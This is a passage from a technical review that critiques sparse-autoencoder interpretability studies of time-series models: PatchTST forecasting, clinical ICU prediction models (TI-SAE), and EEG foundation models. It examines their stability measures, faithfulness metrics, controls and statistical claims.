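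Removing the private dictionaries had a much larger effect, raising the transition rate by 39 to 69%. But Liu and Xie note that the scale of this rate depends on the dictionary's width, and they don't give the formula for the rate. If the formula divides by the total number of features, reducing that number from 3,584 to 2,048 would raise the rate by 75% even if the features behaved as before.

A fairer measure is how many of a patch's 24 strongest features are still among the top 24 in the next patch. The paper's average overlap scores convert to about 10 features for TSAE and 7 for L1 on ETTh1, about 19 and 15 on ETTh2, and about 17 and 14 on ETTm1. This supports the claim that TSAE is more stable, but the comparison uses one seed and includes only L1, which had the highest transition rate of the five methods on every dataset.

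It would also help to divide each feature's change by the change in the hidden activation, as Bhalla and colleagues do for language models, so that a feature isn't penalized for switching when the activation itself has changed sharply.

### Features for slope and volatility

Liu and Xie selected eight shared and four private features from a single training run on each ETT dataset to examine individually. On ETTh1, two shared features had correlations of 0.74 and 0.72 with the absolute slope of the patch. Two private features each had a correlation of 0.60 with the volatility of their variable.

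Liu and Xie chose these examples for their high correlations and present them as illustrations, so the examples don't show what a typical feature is like. Absolute slope is equally high for a steep rise and a steep fall, so neither shared feature is a detector of upward trends. In a patch that follows a straight line, the slope also determines the range between the highest and lowest values, so a feature that tracks range would look much like one that tracks slope. A correlation of 0.74 still leaves 45% of the variance in the feature's strength unexplained by a linear fit.

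They then deleted each selected feature from the copy and measured how far the forecast moved. They compared each one with a control feature that was active about as often (within a factor of 1.4) but correlated less strongly with the physical property. Deleting the shared features moved the forecast 2.04, 2.05 and 2.40 times as far as deleting their controls on the three datasets. For private features, the ratio was 2.97 on ETTh1, 1.06 on ETTh2 and 1.30 on ETTm1.

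The shared features therefore seem to matter more to the forecast than their controls. Unlike the correlations, this result comes from an intervention. But the controls were matched on how often they are active, not on how strongly. If a slope feature typically has strength 2 and its control strength 1, deleting the slope feature could easily move the forecast twice as far, whatever either feature represents. Each measurement also uses the 12 samples on which the feature is most active, where such differences in strength would be largest. Matching the controls on strength as well would show whether the connection with slope contributes to the effect.

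### Whether 200 to 270 active features are sparse

On the ETT datasets, TSAE uses between 205 and 251 features per activation on average, and most of the other methods use 195 to 270. That is roughly a tenth of the 2,048 available, but sparsity also depends on how many numbers the features describe.

Liu and Xie don't state the width of their PatchTST activations. In the original model, the width is 128 by default, but Nie and colleagues reduced it to 16 for ETTh1 and ETTh2 to avoid overfitting. If Liu and Xie kept these settings, TSAE would use 231 active features to describe 16 numbers on ETTh1, about 14 times as many as the 16 independent directions that are enough to represent any such vector exactly. On ETTm1, it would use 205 features to describe 128 numbers. A wider model would lower the ratio of active features to activation entries, but the activations would need about 3,700 entries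 for 231 features to match Mishra's ratio of 64 features to 1,024 entries in Chronos.

The number of active features is also a practical problem, because explaining a forecast requires understanding more than 200 features for every patch. Looking at only the top 24 would make this manageable, but Liu and Xie do this only to measure stability and don't report how well those 24 features preserve the forecast.

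Yıldırım's results suggest that far fewer features might be enough. On the ETT data, dictionaries of only 16 features, with three to five active per patch, changed the forecast error by at most 1%. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since Yıldırım replaced only the feed-forward activations and measured error against the actual values. Still, much of the precision that TSAE gets from its 200-odd features may be unnecessary for the forecast. Liu and Xie varied the number of active features from about 100 to 1,000, so they didn't test as few as Yıldırım did.

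Choosing the wrong number of active features can also distort the features an SAE learns. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from 50 known features, with 11 active on average. An SAE that used 11 features at a time recovered the true ones. One that used 18 mixed some of them together, though many were still correct, and one that used 5 mixed all of them. The SAE that used 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features restricted to the same number, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct features.

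This makes it less surprising that TSAE's reconstructions are more accurate but its features aren't more meaningful. On ETTh2, JumpReLU had the highest reconstruction error of the five methods and by far the highest correlation with physical properties. But a method can do well on both measures. On ETTh1, L1 nearly matched TSAE's accuracy and had the best correlation and calibration.

Karvonen's fine-tuning likewise improved some measures of interpretability and worsened others. Karvonen also suggests that such measures may favour tidy features over the ones a model uses. If so, a lower score wouldn't necessarily mean a worse explanation.

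Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest a way to look for the right number of active features without knowing the true features. In their artificial data, the average absolute cosine between pairs of feature directions was lowest when the SAE used the correct number, because the wrong number made the SAE mix features, and mixed features overlap more. Researchers could calculate this average for SAEs trained on a PatchTST model with 4 to 256 active features and see whether the minimum is near 200.

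## Intensive-care models: features as clinical patterns

TSAE's approach of giving each variable its own dictionary would be hard to extend to intensive-care records, which can have more than a hundred variables. Most are blank at any given hour, because a monitor may record heart rate constantly while a laboratory measures creatinine only once or twice a day. Doctors also look for patterns across several variables. In kidney failure, for example, waste products build up in the blood while urine output falls. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of structure into the features of its Temporal Island SAE (TI-SAE), each of which combines a few variables with up to four stretches of time.

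The sparse autoencoder was trained on frozen models of five architectures. Two are versions of a transformer that sorts measured values into bins, one with pretraining and one without. STraTS is a transformer that takes the numbers directly, HyMaTE combines a transformer with Mamba, another kind of sequence network, and BAT applies attention along both time and variables. The data are 48-hour episodes from two public critical-care databases, MIMIC-III (28,626 episodes) and MIMIC-IV (46,140). The models predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, or a stay of more than seven days. They predict death fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.87, and readmission poorly, at 0.61 to 0.65.

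### A grid of hours and variables

TI-SAE arranges a model's hidden activations on a grid of 48 hours by 135 variables (132 in MIMIC-IV). If $h_{t,v}$ is the activation for variable $v$ at hour $t$, the strength of feature $k$ at that hour is

$$a_k(t) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_v O_{t,v}\, w_{k,v}\,(h_{t,v}\cdot d_k) + b_k\Big).$$

Here $O_{t,v}$ is 1 if the record has a measurement in that cell and 0 otherwise, $d_k$ is a direction in activation space, and $b_k$ is a constant. The weights $w_{k,v}$ determine which variables belong to the feature. At most five of them are above zero in the encoder and at most three in the decoder.

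A small network then reads the feature's strength over the 48 hours and places up to four windows, which the paper calls islands. Each has the shape of a Gaussian curve with centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma$. At hour $t$, the window lets through a share

$$G = e^{-u^2/2}, \qquad u = \frac{t-\mu}{\sigma},$$

of the feature's strength.

The network calculates the windows separately for each patient. The feature's variables and directions are the same for all patients, but the pattern can appear on the first day for one patient and on the second for another.

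With 1,280 features and four windows each, there are 5,120 candidate windows. TI-SAE keeps the 128 with the highest scores, which depend mainly on how strong the feature is inside the window, and suppresses each feature outside its windows. If $\hat{a}_k(t)$ is what remains, the decoder's copy is

$$\hat{h}_{t,v} = \sum_k \hat{a}_k(t)\, w_{k,v}\, p_k + b,$$

where $p_k$ is the feature's output direction. The selected features use about 2.5 windows each on average, so 128 windows correspond to roughly 50 features for a whole 48-hour episode. TSAE used more than 200 for each patch.

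The copies are approximate. Their cosine similarity to the original activations is between 0.83 and 0.91, depending on the architecture. Even at 0.91, a copy misses at least 17% of the activation's squared length.

Feature 886, labeled "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (oliguria means low urine output), combines blood urea nitrogen, creatinine and urine output. In one patient who died, it was active around hour 33. Another kidney feature, labeled "Chronic Kidney Disease with Azotemia", had been active around hour 20.

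Suppose such a feature has weights of 0.5 for creatinine, 0.3 for urea nitrogen and 0.2 for urine. If the products $h_{t,v}\cdot d_k$ at hour 33 are 2, 1 and 1 and the constant is zero, the feature's strength is 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5. A window centred on hour 33 with a width of 3 hours keeps the full strength at hour 33, 61% of it at hour 36 and about 1% at hour 42. At hour 33, the decoder then adds $0.75p_k$ to the creatinine cell, $0.45p_k$ to the urea nitrogen cell and $0.3p_k$ to the urine cell.

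If the record contained only the urine measurement at that hour, the strength would be 0.2 instead of 1.5. A feature's strength therefore depends partly on how many of its variables the staff measured. Since doctors tend to order more tests for sicker patients, a feature could partly track the testing rather than the disease. Uneven measurement can also make a feature simpler than its list of variables suggests. One feature combines temperature, an antibiotic and a type of white blood cell, but the last two appear so rarely in the records that Yeo and colleagues call the feature effectively a detector for one variable.

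The training loss also includes a penalty for mixing organ systems. Yeo and colleagues sorted the variables into ten groups, such as kidney, liver and breathing, and allowed 24 variables to belong to two. The penalty is

$$L_{\text{organ}} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \max_j \frac{\sum_{v \in j} w_{k,v}}{\sum_v w_{k,v}},$$

where $K$ is the number of features and $j$ runs over the groups. For each feature, the fraction is the largest share of its weight that falls in one group. The kidney feature above has a share of 1 and adds nothing to the penalty. If its variable with weight 0.2 measured consciousness instead, the share would be 0.8.

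### Selecting the features behind a prediction

A feature can be strong in a patient without affecting the prediction, so TI-SAE has a separate selector. Yeo and colleagues train it after freezing the dictionary. A small network scores each candidate window using its position and width, the feature's strength and variables, the amount of measured data in the window, and the model's summary of the patient. The scores become weights that add up to 64 windows.

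The selector's loss compares several versions of the prediction, all in log-odds:

$$L_{\text{sel}} = (z_{\text{keep}} - z_{\text{model}})^2 + 0.1\,\max\big(0,\; 0.5 - c\,(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{drop}})\big).$$

The original model's prediction is $z_{\text{model}}$, and $c$ is 1 if that prediction is positive and −1 if negative. The other three predictions come from copies with only the selected windows, everything except those windows, and a full set of strong windows. The squared term rewards the selector for finding windows that reproduce the prediction on their own. The other term rewards the selector if removing those windows weakens the prediction by at least 0.5.

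Ranking the windows by strength instead of using the selector lowered the faithfulness score on the binned transformer without pretraining from 0.086 to 0.037, below the 0.060 for integrated gradients. The strongest features are therefore a poor guide to what this model's predictions depend on.

### AOPC and the replacement rule

The faithfulness score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Each method ranks the measurements in a patient's record by importance. The test replaces or deletes a growing fraction of them, starting with the most important, and averages the drop in the prediction:

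$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\big[\,p(x) - p(x^{\setminus f})\,\big].$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the outcome that the model predicts, and $x^{\setminus f}$ is the record without the top fraction $f$. Yeo and colleagues use fractions from 5 to 50%. If a probability of 0.80 fell to 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65 in three steps, the AOPC would be 0.10.

AOPC scores for different models aren't comparable. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two linear models of four inputs, whose correct explanations are known. The inputs contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. A perfect ranking scores 0.75 on the first and 0.90 on the second, because the second model relies more on a single input. So TI-SAE's higher score on HyMaTE than on BAT doesn't mean it explains HyMaTE better. We can only use AOPC to compare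 methods on the same architecture.

The result also depends on how a measurement is removed. Yeo and colleagues mainly replace it with the patient's value for the same variable that is nearest in time, which they consider the most realistic option. They also tested deleting the measurement and, separately, replacing it with the variable's median. Each cell below gives TI-SAE's AOPC, followed by the best score among the other methods, averaged over tasks and datasets.

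| Architecture | Nearest value | Deletion | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binned transformer | 0.086 / 0.063 | 0.197 / 0.191 | 0.092 / 0.100 |
| Binned, pretrained | 0.076 / 0.054 | 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.071 / 0.086 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 / 0.062 | 0.118 / 0.143 | 0.099 / 0.098 |
| BAT | 0.043 / 0.037 | 0.074 / 0.100 | 0.038 / 0.071 |
| STraTS | 0.016 / 0.071 | 0.067 / 0.252 | 0.015 / 0.106 |

TI-SAE leads on four of the five architectures under the main rule. Under the alternative rules, it leads on two with deletion and one with median replacement, but these three leads are small enough to be noise.

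Part of the reason may be that each replacement rule suits some methods better than others. Integrated gradients, which scores highest under median replacement on three architectures, also measures importance by moving each value away from the median. TI-SAE tends to highlight whole stretches of a variable. If the nearest-value rule takes replacements only from outside the removed set, the nearest remaining value is farther away for a long stretch than for scattered readings, so it is more likely to differ from the original.

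Using AOPC alone also hides some disagreement between measures of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that comprehensiveness (the effect of removing the important inputs) and sufficiency (what is lost by keeping only those inputs) can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. This happens in Yeo and colleagues' results for death in MIMIC-IV with the binned transformer. TI-SAE has a higher AOPC (0.102) than TSR (0.077), a gradient method that scores times and variables in separate steps. But keeping only the top 10% of measurements loses more of the prediction with TI-SAE's ranking (0.048) than with TSR's (0.033).

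The comparison also seems to lack a strong competitor, attention weighted by gradients. Yeo and colleagues appear to have tested only plain attention. In a separate benchmark on MIMIC-IV, *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that gradient-weighted attention beat integrated gradients in four of six comparisons and ran about 15 times faster.

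### The failure on STraTS

On STraTS, TI-SAE scored 0.016 under the main rule, compared with 0.071 for TSR. The gap may be larger, because DynaMask, which learns a mask for each patient, averages about 0.09 on STraTS in the paper's detailed results but 0.034 in its summary table.

Most transformers add each layer's input $x$ to its output $h$ and normalize the sum, but STraTS averages them, $(x+h)/2$. Yeo and colleagues argue that repeated averaging makes the activations of different measurements too similar for TI-SAE to separate them by variable. When they replaced the average with $\text{LayerNorm}(x+h)$ and retrained the model to predict death in MIMIC-III, TI-SAE's score rose from 0.015 to 0.044.

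This experiment doesn't show that averaging is the cause. The average is the sum divided by two, and LayerNorm removes constant factors, so normalizing $(x+h)/2$ would give practically the same result as normalizing $x+h$. The effective change was therefore the added normalization. TI-SAE still did not score best on the modified model, where TSR scored 0.050 and integrated gradients 0.048. An explanation that works only after retraining a different version of the model is also of limited use to someone who already uses STraTS.

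### Ratings by clinicians and a language model

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the feature labels. For each feature, it was given the three main variables, the strength of the feature's association with death, and up to 20 example episodes. It labelled the 479 features in the main dictionary that were active in more than 1% of episodes. This dictionary is used to explain the binned transformer's predictions of death in MIMIC-III.

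Four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, rated a sample of 30 labels from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40. No label got a 1, but six got a 2 from at least one clinician. A typical complaint was that a label named a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock, when the variables couldn't distinguish it from other kinds of shock.

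The ratings show that the labels mostly fit the examples, but not that they would fit other episodes, because the clinicians saw much the same information as the language model, including episodes chosen for high activity. A better test would have been to give clinicians a label and ask them to predict which new patients would activate the feature. Labels for random groups of variables would also have been a useful comparison, since clinicians may give a fluent label for three kidney measurements a 4 whether or not an SAE produced the group. Agreement between the clinicians was fair at best, with weighted kappas (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) from 0.11 to 0.47.

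Yeo and colleagues also compared written explanations of individual predictions. Claude wrote one explanation from TI-SAE's top five features and another from the measurements that a competing method ranked highest. Claude had the patient's full table of values in both cases. GPT-4o and the four clinicians then chose between the explanations for 50 patients. When the competing method was integrated gradients, GPT-4o chose TI-SAE's explanation as better at identifying clinical concepts 33 times to 15, and the majority of clinicians chose it 39 times to 4. The clinicians also rated it more useful for deciding what to do next, by 23 to 9 with 18 ties.

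The clinicians' majority vote on faithfulness was a tie for 42 of the 50 patients, and the other eight were split evenly. Faithfulness here meant only that the text matched the analysis given to Claude, so even a high score wouldn't have shown that the analysis matched the model.

When Yeo and colleagues removed the labels and descriptions from TI-SAE's features, its lead over integrated gradients on clinical concepts shrank from 33–15 to 24–23. The lead recovered to 31–19 when they added a summary of how each feature behaves across patients, still without a label. But when they let a language model group the competing method's measurements into concepts for each patient, TI-SAE lost 11–39. Most of its advantage in written explanations therefore seems to arise because a language model has already turned numbers into medical terms. A shared dictionary is still useful in practice because its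 labels stay the same from patient to patient, so people can check and correct them once.

### Retraining and newer patients

To test stability, Yeo and colleagues trained TI-SAE three times on the same frozen model with different random seeds and paired similar features. The paired features had an average decoder cosine similarity of 0.724, and 77% of pairs shared at least two of their three main variables. For random pairs, the figures were 0.034 and 1.2%.

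The decoder cosine compares the variable weights $w_k$, not directions in activation space. Two features that each have three equal weights and share two variables have a cosine of 0.67, so both figures mainly show that paired features use similar variables.

Random partners are also too easy a comparison, because the real pairs come from a search for the best match among 1,280 features. The organ penalty makes good matches likely even between unrelated dictionaries. The kidney group's 16 variables can form 560 sets of three, and 40 of these share at least two variables with any given set. If each dictionary had 128 kidney features with randomly chosen kidney variables, a feature in one would share at least two variables with about nine features in the other. Even in the largest groups, with 27 variables, it would have about three such matches. A 77% overlap may therefore be weak evidence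 of what the SAE learned from the activations.

Yeo and colleagues also compared dictionaries across architectures. Between the binned transformer's dictionary and those of the other four models, 78 to 88% of pairs shared at least two variables, at least as many as after retraining the dictionary on the same model. They conclude that the groupings come largely from the data.

A more informative measure is how strongly paired features correlate across patients. This correlation was 0.41 when the autoencoder was retrained on the same model, but only 0.11 to 0.25 across architectures. The features therefore seem partly specific to the model, though 0.41 is modest for features that are supposed to be the same.

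An ordinary SAE on a related model also gave unstable features. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, trained TopK SAEs with 16 active features on a transformer that generates sequences of coded hospital events. Only 21% of the features recurred across three seeds, using a cosine of 0.7 as the threshold. The two studies measure different things, so this doesn't show that TI-SAE is more stable. (Language-model SAEs have a similar problem.)

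Yeo and colleagues also tested the binned transformer, dictionary and selector from MIMIC-III on MIMIC-IV without retraining them. They used only MIMIC-IV admissions from 2014 or later to avoid patients who appear in both databases. For predictions of death, TI-SAE's AOPC fell from 0.149 to 0.130, while that of integrated gradients fell from 0.086 to 0.045. Plain attention's AOPC fell the least, from 0.100 to 0.097, but remained lower than TI-SAE's.

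This is good evidence that the explanations still work on newer patients, at least for one architecture and one task. Both databases come from the same institution, so it doesn't test the explanations at another hospital. The dictionary also fit the new data less well in one respect, as the number of features that TI-SAE never selected rose from 26 to 440, about a third of the dictionary.

### Where the readability comes from

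Yeo and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time to see what each contributes, using the binned transformer's predictions of death in MIMIC-III. They found that some parts affect faithfulness, while others make the features readable.

Allowing each feature to use any number of variables cut AOPC from 0.149 to 0.061. Each feature then involved 22 to 37 variables, which would make it very hard to name. Removing the time windows left AOPC almost unchanged at 0.145, but the features' activity was then spread nearly evenly across all 48 hours, so they no longer showed when a problem occurred.

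Removing the organ penalty raised AOPC to 0.184. This is probably a real improvement, since the standard deviation between seeds was 0.006 in a related test. But the share of features with at least two variables from one organ system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%. Without the penalty, a feature might combine urea nitrogen, eye-opening on a coma scale, and insulin instead of three kidney measurements.

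The 36.9% figure is about what chance would produce. If three variables were drawn at random from the paper's lists, two would come from the same group about 41% of the time, or 33% if we ignore the catch-all group "Other". Without the penalty, the features therefore don't seem to follow organ systems. Another part of the loss, which pushes features towards different variables, may have broken up some natural groups. Still, the organ-by-organ dictionary seems to come mainly from the training objective rather than from how the model organizes its activations.

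All SAEs rely on assumptions of this kind. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) argue in *Priors in time* that standard SAEs implicitly treat concepts as independent from one moment to the next, and Bhalla and colleagues say this neglect of time leads to very local features. TI-SAE assumes instead that patterns last for a while and involve a few related variables. These assumptions are sensible for illness, but they may not hold for a network that predicts death, because it may have learned to combine variables in ways no doctor would.

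Yeo and colleagues also tried a standard TopK SAE without the grid. Its ten strongest features for one patient were active in every patient, and the language model gave them contradictory labels, such as stable vital signs and low blood pressure requiring drugs. The labelling wasn't entirely fair, because the language model was given whole patient records. A standard SAE records which measurements activate each feature, so Yeo and colleagues could have given the language model only those measurements.

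Some features can be readable without an organ penalty. One feature found by Sainsbury and colleagues is active on three classes of drugs that doctors use to sedate patients on ventilators. However, Sainsbury and colleagues chose examples that were concentrated in one broad category, such as medication, so it is unclear how common such clear features are.

With a selector and added information about variables, the standard SAE reached an AOPC of 0.155, slightly above TI-SAE's 0.149. A selector working directly on the hidden activations reached only 0.038. A dictionary therefore seems to help a lot, but Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in faithfulness doesn't require TI-SAE's special structure.

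### Clinical plausibility and what the model uses

Yeo and colleagues tested clinical plausibility separately by checking whether each method highlights measurements that count as severe on SOFA, a standard score for organ failure. TI-SAE had the highest average AUROC only on the binned transformer without pretraining, at 0.593. Its AUROC for that architecture ranged from 0.756 for death in MIMIC-III to 0.312 for long stays in MIMIC-IV, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

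A low score on this test doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is bad. About 86% of the patients survived, and when a model correctly predicts survival, it may well be relying on normal readings. TI-SAE has features for stable blood pressure and a normal acid–base balance, and patients with these features active had about a seventh of other patients' odds of dying. An explanation that highlights such readings could be completely faithful, but they would count as mistakes on the SOFA test.

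Choosing a layer for plausibility can also reduce measured faithfulness. On the pretrained transformer, a dictionary for the fourth-to-last layer had an AOPC of 0.216 for death in MIMIC-III. Yeo and colleagues instead chose the third-to-last layer, with an AOPC of 0.091, because plausibility at the other layer was close to random on several tasks. This choice is reasonable if doctors have to read the result. The less plausible layer may be more interesting for finding out what the model relies on, especially if the model has learned something wrong.

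AOPC provides limited evidence about the model. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) generated series in which the pattern separating two classes was at a known location. Scores based on replacing inputs correlated only weakly with whether an explanation had found that location. AOPC also tests the measurements a feature points to rather than the feature itself.

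For more direct evidence, Yeo and colleagues deleted selected features from the copy for 500 patients. Deleting the 26 that the selector ranked highest changed the predicted probability of death by 0.170, compared with 0.099 for 26 selected features chosen at random. Both changes are measured against the untouched model, so they include the effect of swapping in the copy, which cancels out in the 0.071 difference between them. The ranking therefore picks out features that matter more, but these may simply have been stronger, because the random deletions weren't matched for strength. The measure also ignores whether the predicted risk went up or down.

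An SAE can also lose much of the predictive information in a model's activations, even when its features look sensible. Using the first 48 hours of MIMIC-IV records, Sainsbury and colleagues predicted death with an AUROC of 0.914 from the original activations but only 0.836 from the SAE features. A simple count of the types of events in the record gave 0.864. The features did better than the activations when the data covered the whole stay, but those records include events such as comfort-care orders, which practically reveal the outcome.

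None of these results shows that a particular feature does what its label implies. If feature 886 does, deleting it should lower the predicted risk of death for patients with failing kidneys and change little for other patients. Sainsbury and colleagues tried a similar test, changing features related to warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, to see whether this affected the clotting results that the model generated. The effects were larger than those of random controls in three of four conditions, but not statistically significant.

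## EEG models: testing whether features respond to a brain rhythm

Sainsbury and colleagues changed an SAE's features and looked for an effect on the output. Researchers can also test a feature's label by editing the input and checking whether the feature responds. This is hard with hospital records, because researchers can't remove kidney failure from a patient's chart and keep the rest realistic. It is easier with brain signals, where a filter can remove a single rhythm.

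Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Clinicians describe the signal partly by how strongly it oscillates at different frequencies. The alpha band covers oscillations of about 8 to 12 cycles per second (Hz), which are strongest at the back of the head when a person rests with closed eyes.

Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, examine a common way of naming features. Researchers remove a concept from the input, see a feature's activity change, and name the feature after the concept. Some features react to any disturbance, so a careful researcher also removes something else for comparison. But EEG is much stronger at low frequencies than at high ones. Removing alpha therefore changes the signal far more than removing an equally wide band at 30–34 Hz, and a feature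 that reacts to any disturbance will react more to the loss of alpha, whatever it represents. (Labels from artificial series, like Mishra's for Chronos, could have the same problem if the level shifts were larger than the cycles.)

### Twenty-seven comparisons

Cao and colleagues used two EEG foundation models, CBraMod and REVE, and an image model, DINOv3, which received each recording as a picture with one row per electrode. The recordings came from three public datasets in which people imagined movements, did mental arithmetic or imagined speaking. For each model and dataset, the team trained TopK SAEs with 32 active features on early, middle and late layers, giving 27 configurations.

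They ran the test recordings through each frozen model three times: unedited, without alpha, and without the 30–34 Hz control band. For each feature $j$, they calculated $f_j$, the fraction of tokens on which it is active. Their response ratio is

$$R = \frac{\text{mean}_j\,\big|f_j^{(\alpha)} - f_j^{(\text{clean})}\big|}{\text{mean}_j\,\big|f_j^{(\text{control})} - f_j^{(\text{clean})}\big|}.$$

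Suppose a dictionary has two features. Removing alpha changes how often they are active by 0.3 and 0.1 percentage points, and removing the control band changes this by 0.1 and 0 points. The averages are 0.2 and 0.05, so $R$ is 4. $R$ uses absolute changes because a TopK autoencoder always has the same number of active features. If one becomes active less often, others must become active more often, so the signed changes would average to zero.

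At full strength, removing alpha produced a larger response than the control edit in all 27 configurations, with an average ratio of 7.33. This is weaker evidence for alpha features than it would usually seem, because the alpha edit also moved the signal 8.25 times as far as the control edit on the movement data, 6.05 times as far on mental arithmetic and 3.39 times as far on imagined speech.

### Scaling down the larger edit

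To make the edits comparable, Cao and colleagues measured how far each one moves a recording $x$. If $x'$ is the edited recording, the distortion is

$$D = \frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x \rVert_2^2},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For each recording, they kept the smaller edit at full strength and mixed the larger one with the original:

$$x(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda\,x', \qquad \lambda = \sqrt{D_{\text{small}}/D_{\text{large}}}.$$

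Suppose removing alpha gives a distortion of 0.25 and removing the control band gives 0.0036. Then $\lambda = \sqrt{0.0036/0.25} = 0.12$, so the new alpha edit is 88% original recording and 12% filtered recording. Its difference from the original is 12% as large as when alpha is fully removed. Distortion scales with the square of that difference, so it falls to 0.12² × 0.25 = 0.0036, the same as for the control.

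These numbers are realistic, since 0.12 is the median weight on the movement data. The median is 0.15 on mental arithmetic and 0.36 on imagined speech. The matched experiment therefore compares slightly weakening alpha with completely removing the control band.

The two edits also remove different amounts of power. If the filter removes its band completely and leaves the rest of the signal unchanged, alpha makes up 25% of the signal's power in the example and the control band makes up 0.36%. Weakening alpha's amplitude by 12% lowers its power by about 23%, which removes 5.6% of the signal's total power, almost 16 times what the control edit removes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their matching doesn't equalize the power removed.

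There is probably no single correct measure of an edit's size. *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models* (Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou, 2026) added rhythms to recordings and scaled each one to the power already in its own band. By that standard, the original edits were already equal, since both removed a whole band. The full-strength ratio of 7.33 shows that the features' activity depends much more on the alpha in ordinary recordings than on the 30–34 Hz activity. It doesn't show that the features are especially tuned to alpha, because the recordings contain more alpha to remove.

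### The remaining preference for alpha

After matching, the average ratio fell from 7.33 to 1.42, and 19 of the 27 configurations had ratios above one. The next table shows Cao and colleagues' matched ratios, averaged over the three depths.

| Model | Imagined movement | Mental arithmetic | Imagined speech | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVE | 1.62 | 1.46 | 2.36 | 1.81 |
| CBraMod | 1.12 | 1.02 | 2.10 | 1.41 |
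| DINOv3 (images) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| All three | 1.19 | 1.11 | 1.95 | 1.42 |

Much of the remaining preference comes from the imagined speech dataset, where all nine ratios are above one. On the other two datasets, the ratios average 1.15, and only 10 of 18 are above one. The late layers of REVE on imagined speech have by far the highest ratio, 3.74.

The image model is a useful comparison because it was trained on pictures. Its ratio on imagined speech is still 1.39, so part of the excess there may come from the recordings or the filters rather than from anything a model learned about the brain. But both EEG models have higher ratios than the image model on every dataset, which is some evidence that EEG training matters. This evidence is limited because the models also differ in architecture and some of the image model's dictionaries are proportionally smaller.

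The changes are small. Averaged over configurations, the matched alpha edit changed how often a feature was active by 0.0364 percentage points and the control changed it by 0.0310, a difference of about one token in 18,500. The ratio of these two averages is 1.17. Averaging the 27 separate ratios gives a higher figure, 1.42, because it gives more weight to configurations where the control had little effect.

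Cao and colleagues also tried correcting for size afterwards by dividing the full-strength responses by the size of each edit. Dividing by the distance the signal moved gives a ratio of 1.32, close to the matched result. Dividing by the power removed gives 0.28, with no configuration above one. The ratios differ because removed power grows roughly with the square of distance. If features respond in proportion to distance, an edit that moves the signal eight times as far produces eight times the response but removes about 64 times the power, so dividing by power makes the larger edit look weak. Scaling down the edit before running the model is better because it doesn't require assuming how the response grows with the size of the edit, though it still requires choosing a measure of size.

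Resampling the test subjects gave an interval of 1.29 to 1.49 for the average ratio. Cao and colleagues say this interval is probably too narrow to describe the uncertainty for new people. The movement data has only two test subjects, and the mental arithmetic data has four. With two people, resampling can produce only three different groups: both of them, or either one counted twice. Cao and colleagues also trained only one SAE for most configurations, and the few they repeated with other seeds were not part of the matched experiment.

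### Sensitivity, specificity and meaning

Cao and colleagues rank the claims that such an experiment might support. The weakest is sensitivity, which means that features change when someone edits the input. Specificity means that they change more for the targeted edit than for a range of other edits of the same size. Calling something an alpha feature is a stronger claim, about meaning, because it specifies what the feature represents.

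The full-strength experiment shows that the features are sensitive to alpha (8–12 Hz). The matched experiment shows that, at equal distortion, they are on average more sensitive to alpha than to one other band, 30–34 Hz. With only one control band, this doesn't establish that the features respond specifically to alpha. *Aperiodic and low frequency spectral bias in reconstruction based EEG foundation models* (Kommineni, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that EEG models trained mainly by reconstruction have activations biased by frequency and towards the signal's non-rhythmic background. A model that is more sensitive to slow activity in general would also respond more to 8–12 Hz than to 30–34 Hz. Matched edits at 4–8 Hz and 13–17 Hz would help to distinguish this general sensitivity from a specific response to alpha, as would random noise of the same size.

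Avramidis and colleagues' experiments show how much a control can change the conclusion. They trained a linear classifier to detect seizures from each EEG model's activations, then added artificial seizure patterns to recordings without seizures. With the LaBraM model, the predicted probability of a seizure rose by 0.131 for a rhythmic discharge and 0.055 for a spike-and-wave pattern. Noise of the same power raised it by 0.115, more than the average increase from the two patterns, so the classifier's response was not specific to seizure patterns. With REVE, the two patterns raised the probability by 0.113 and 0.097, while noise lowered it by 0.053.

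They also tested whether a classifier could identify which of four rhythms had been added to a recording, using only the direction in which the activations moved. The classifier could identify much weaker rhythms from REVE's activations than from CBraMod's, and with CBraMod it did worst on weak theta (the band just below alpha) and alpha. This agrees with REVE's higher ratios in Cao and colleagues' experiment. This test is also closer to a test of specificity, since the classifier has to separate alpha from three other rhythms. But it uses whole activations, and a classifier can succeed by combining hundreds of entries even when no single feature represents alpha.

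Cao and colleagues' ratio has the same limitation because it averages over the whole dictionary. A ratio of 1.4 could come from a few features that respond strongly to alpha or from thousands that each respond slightly more to alpha than to the control. Only the first case would justify naming individual features.

### Alpha power in unedited recordings

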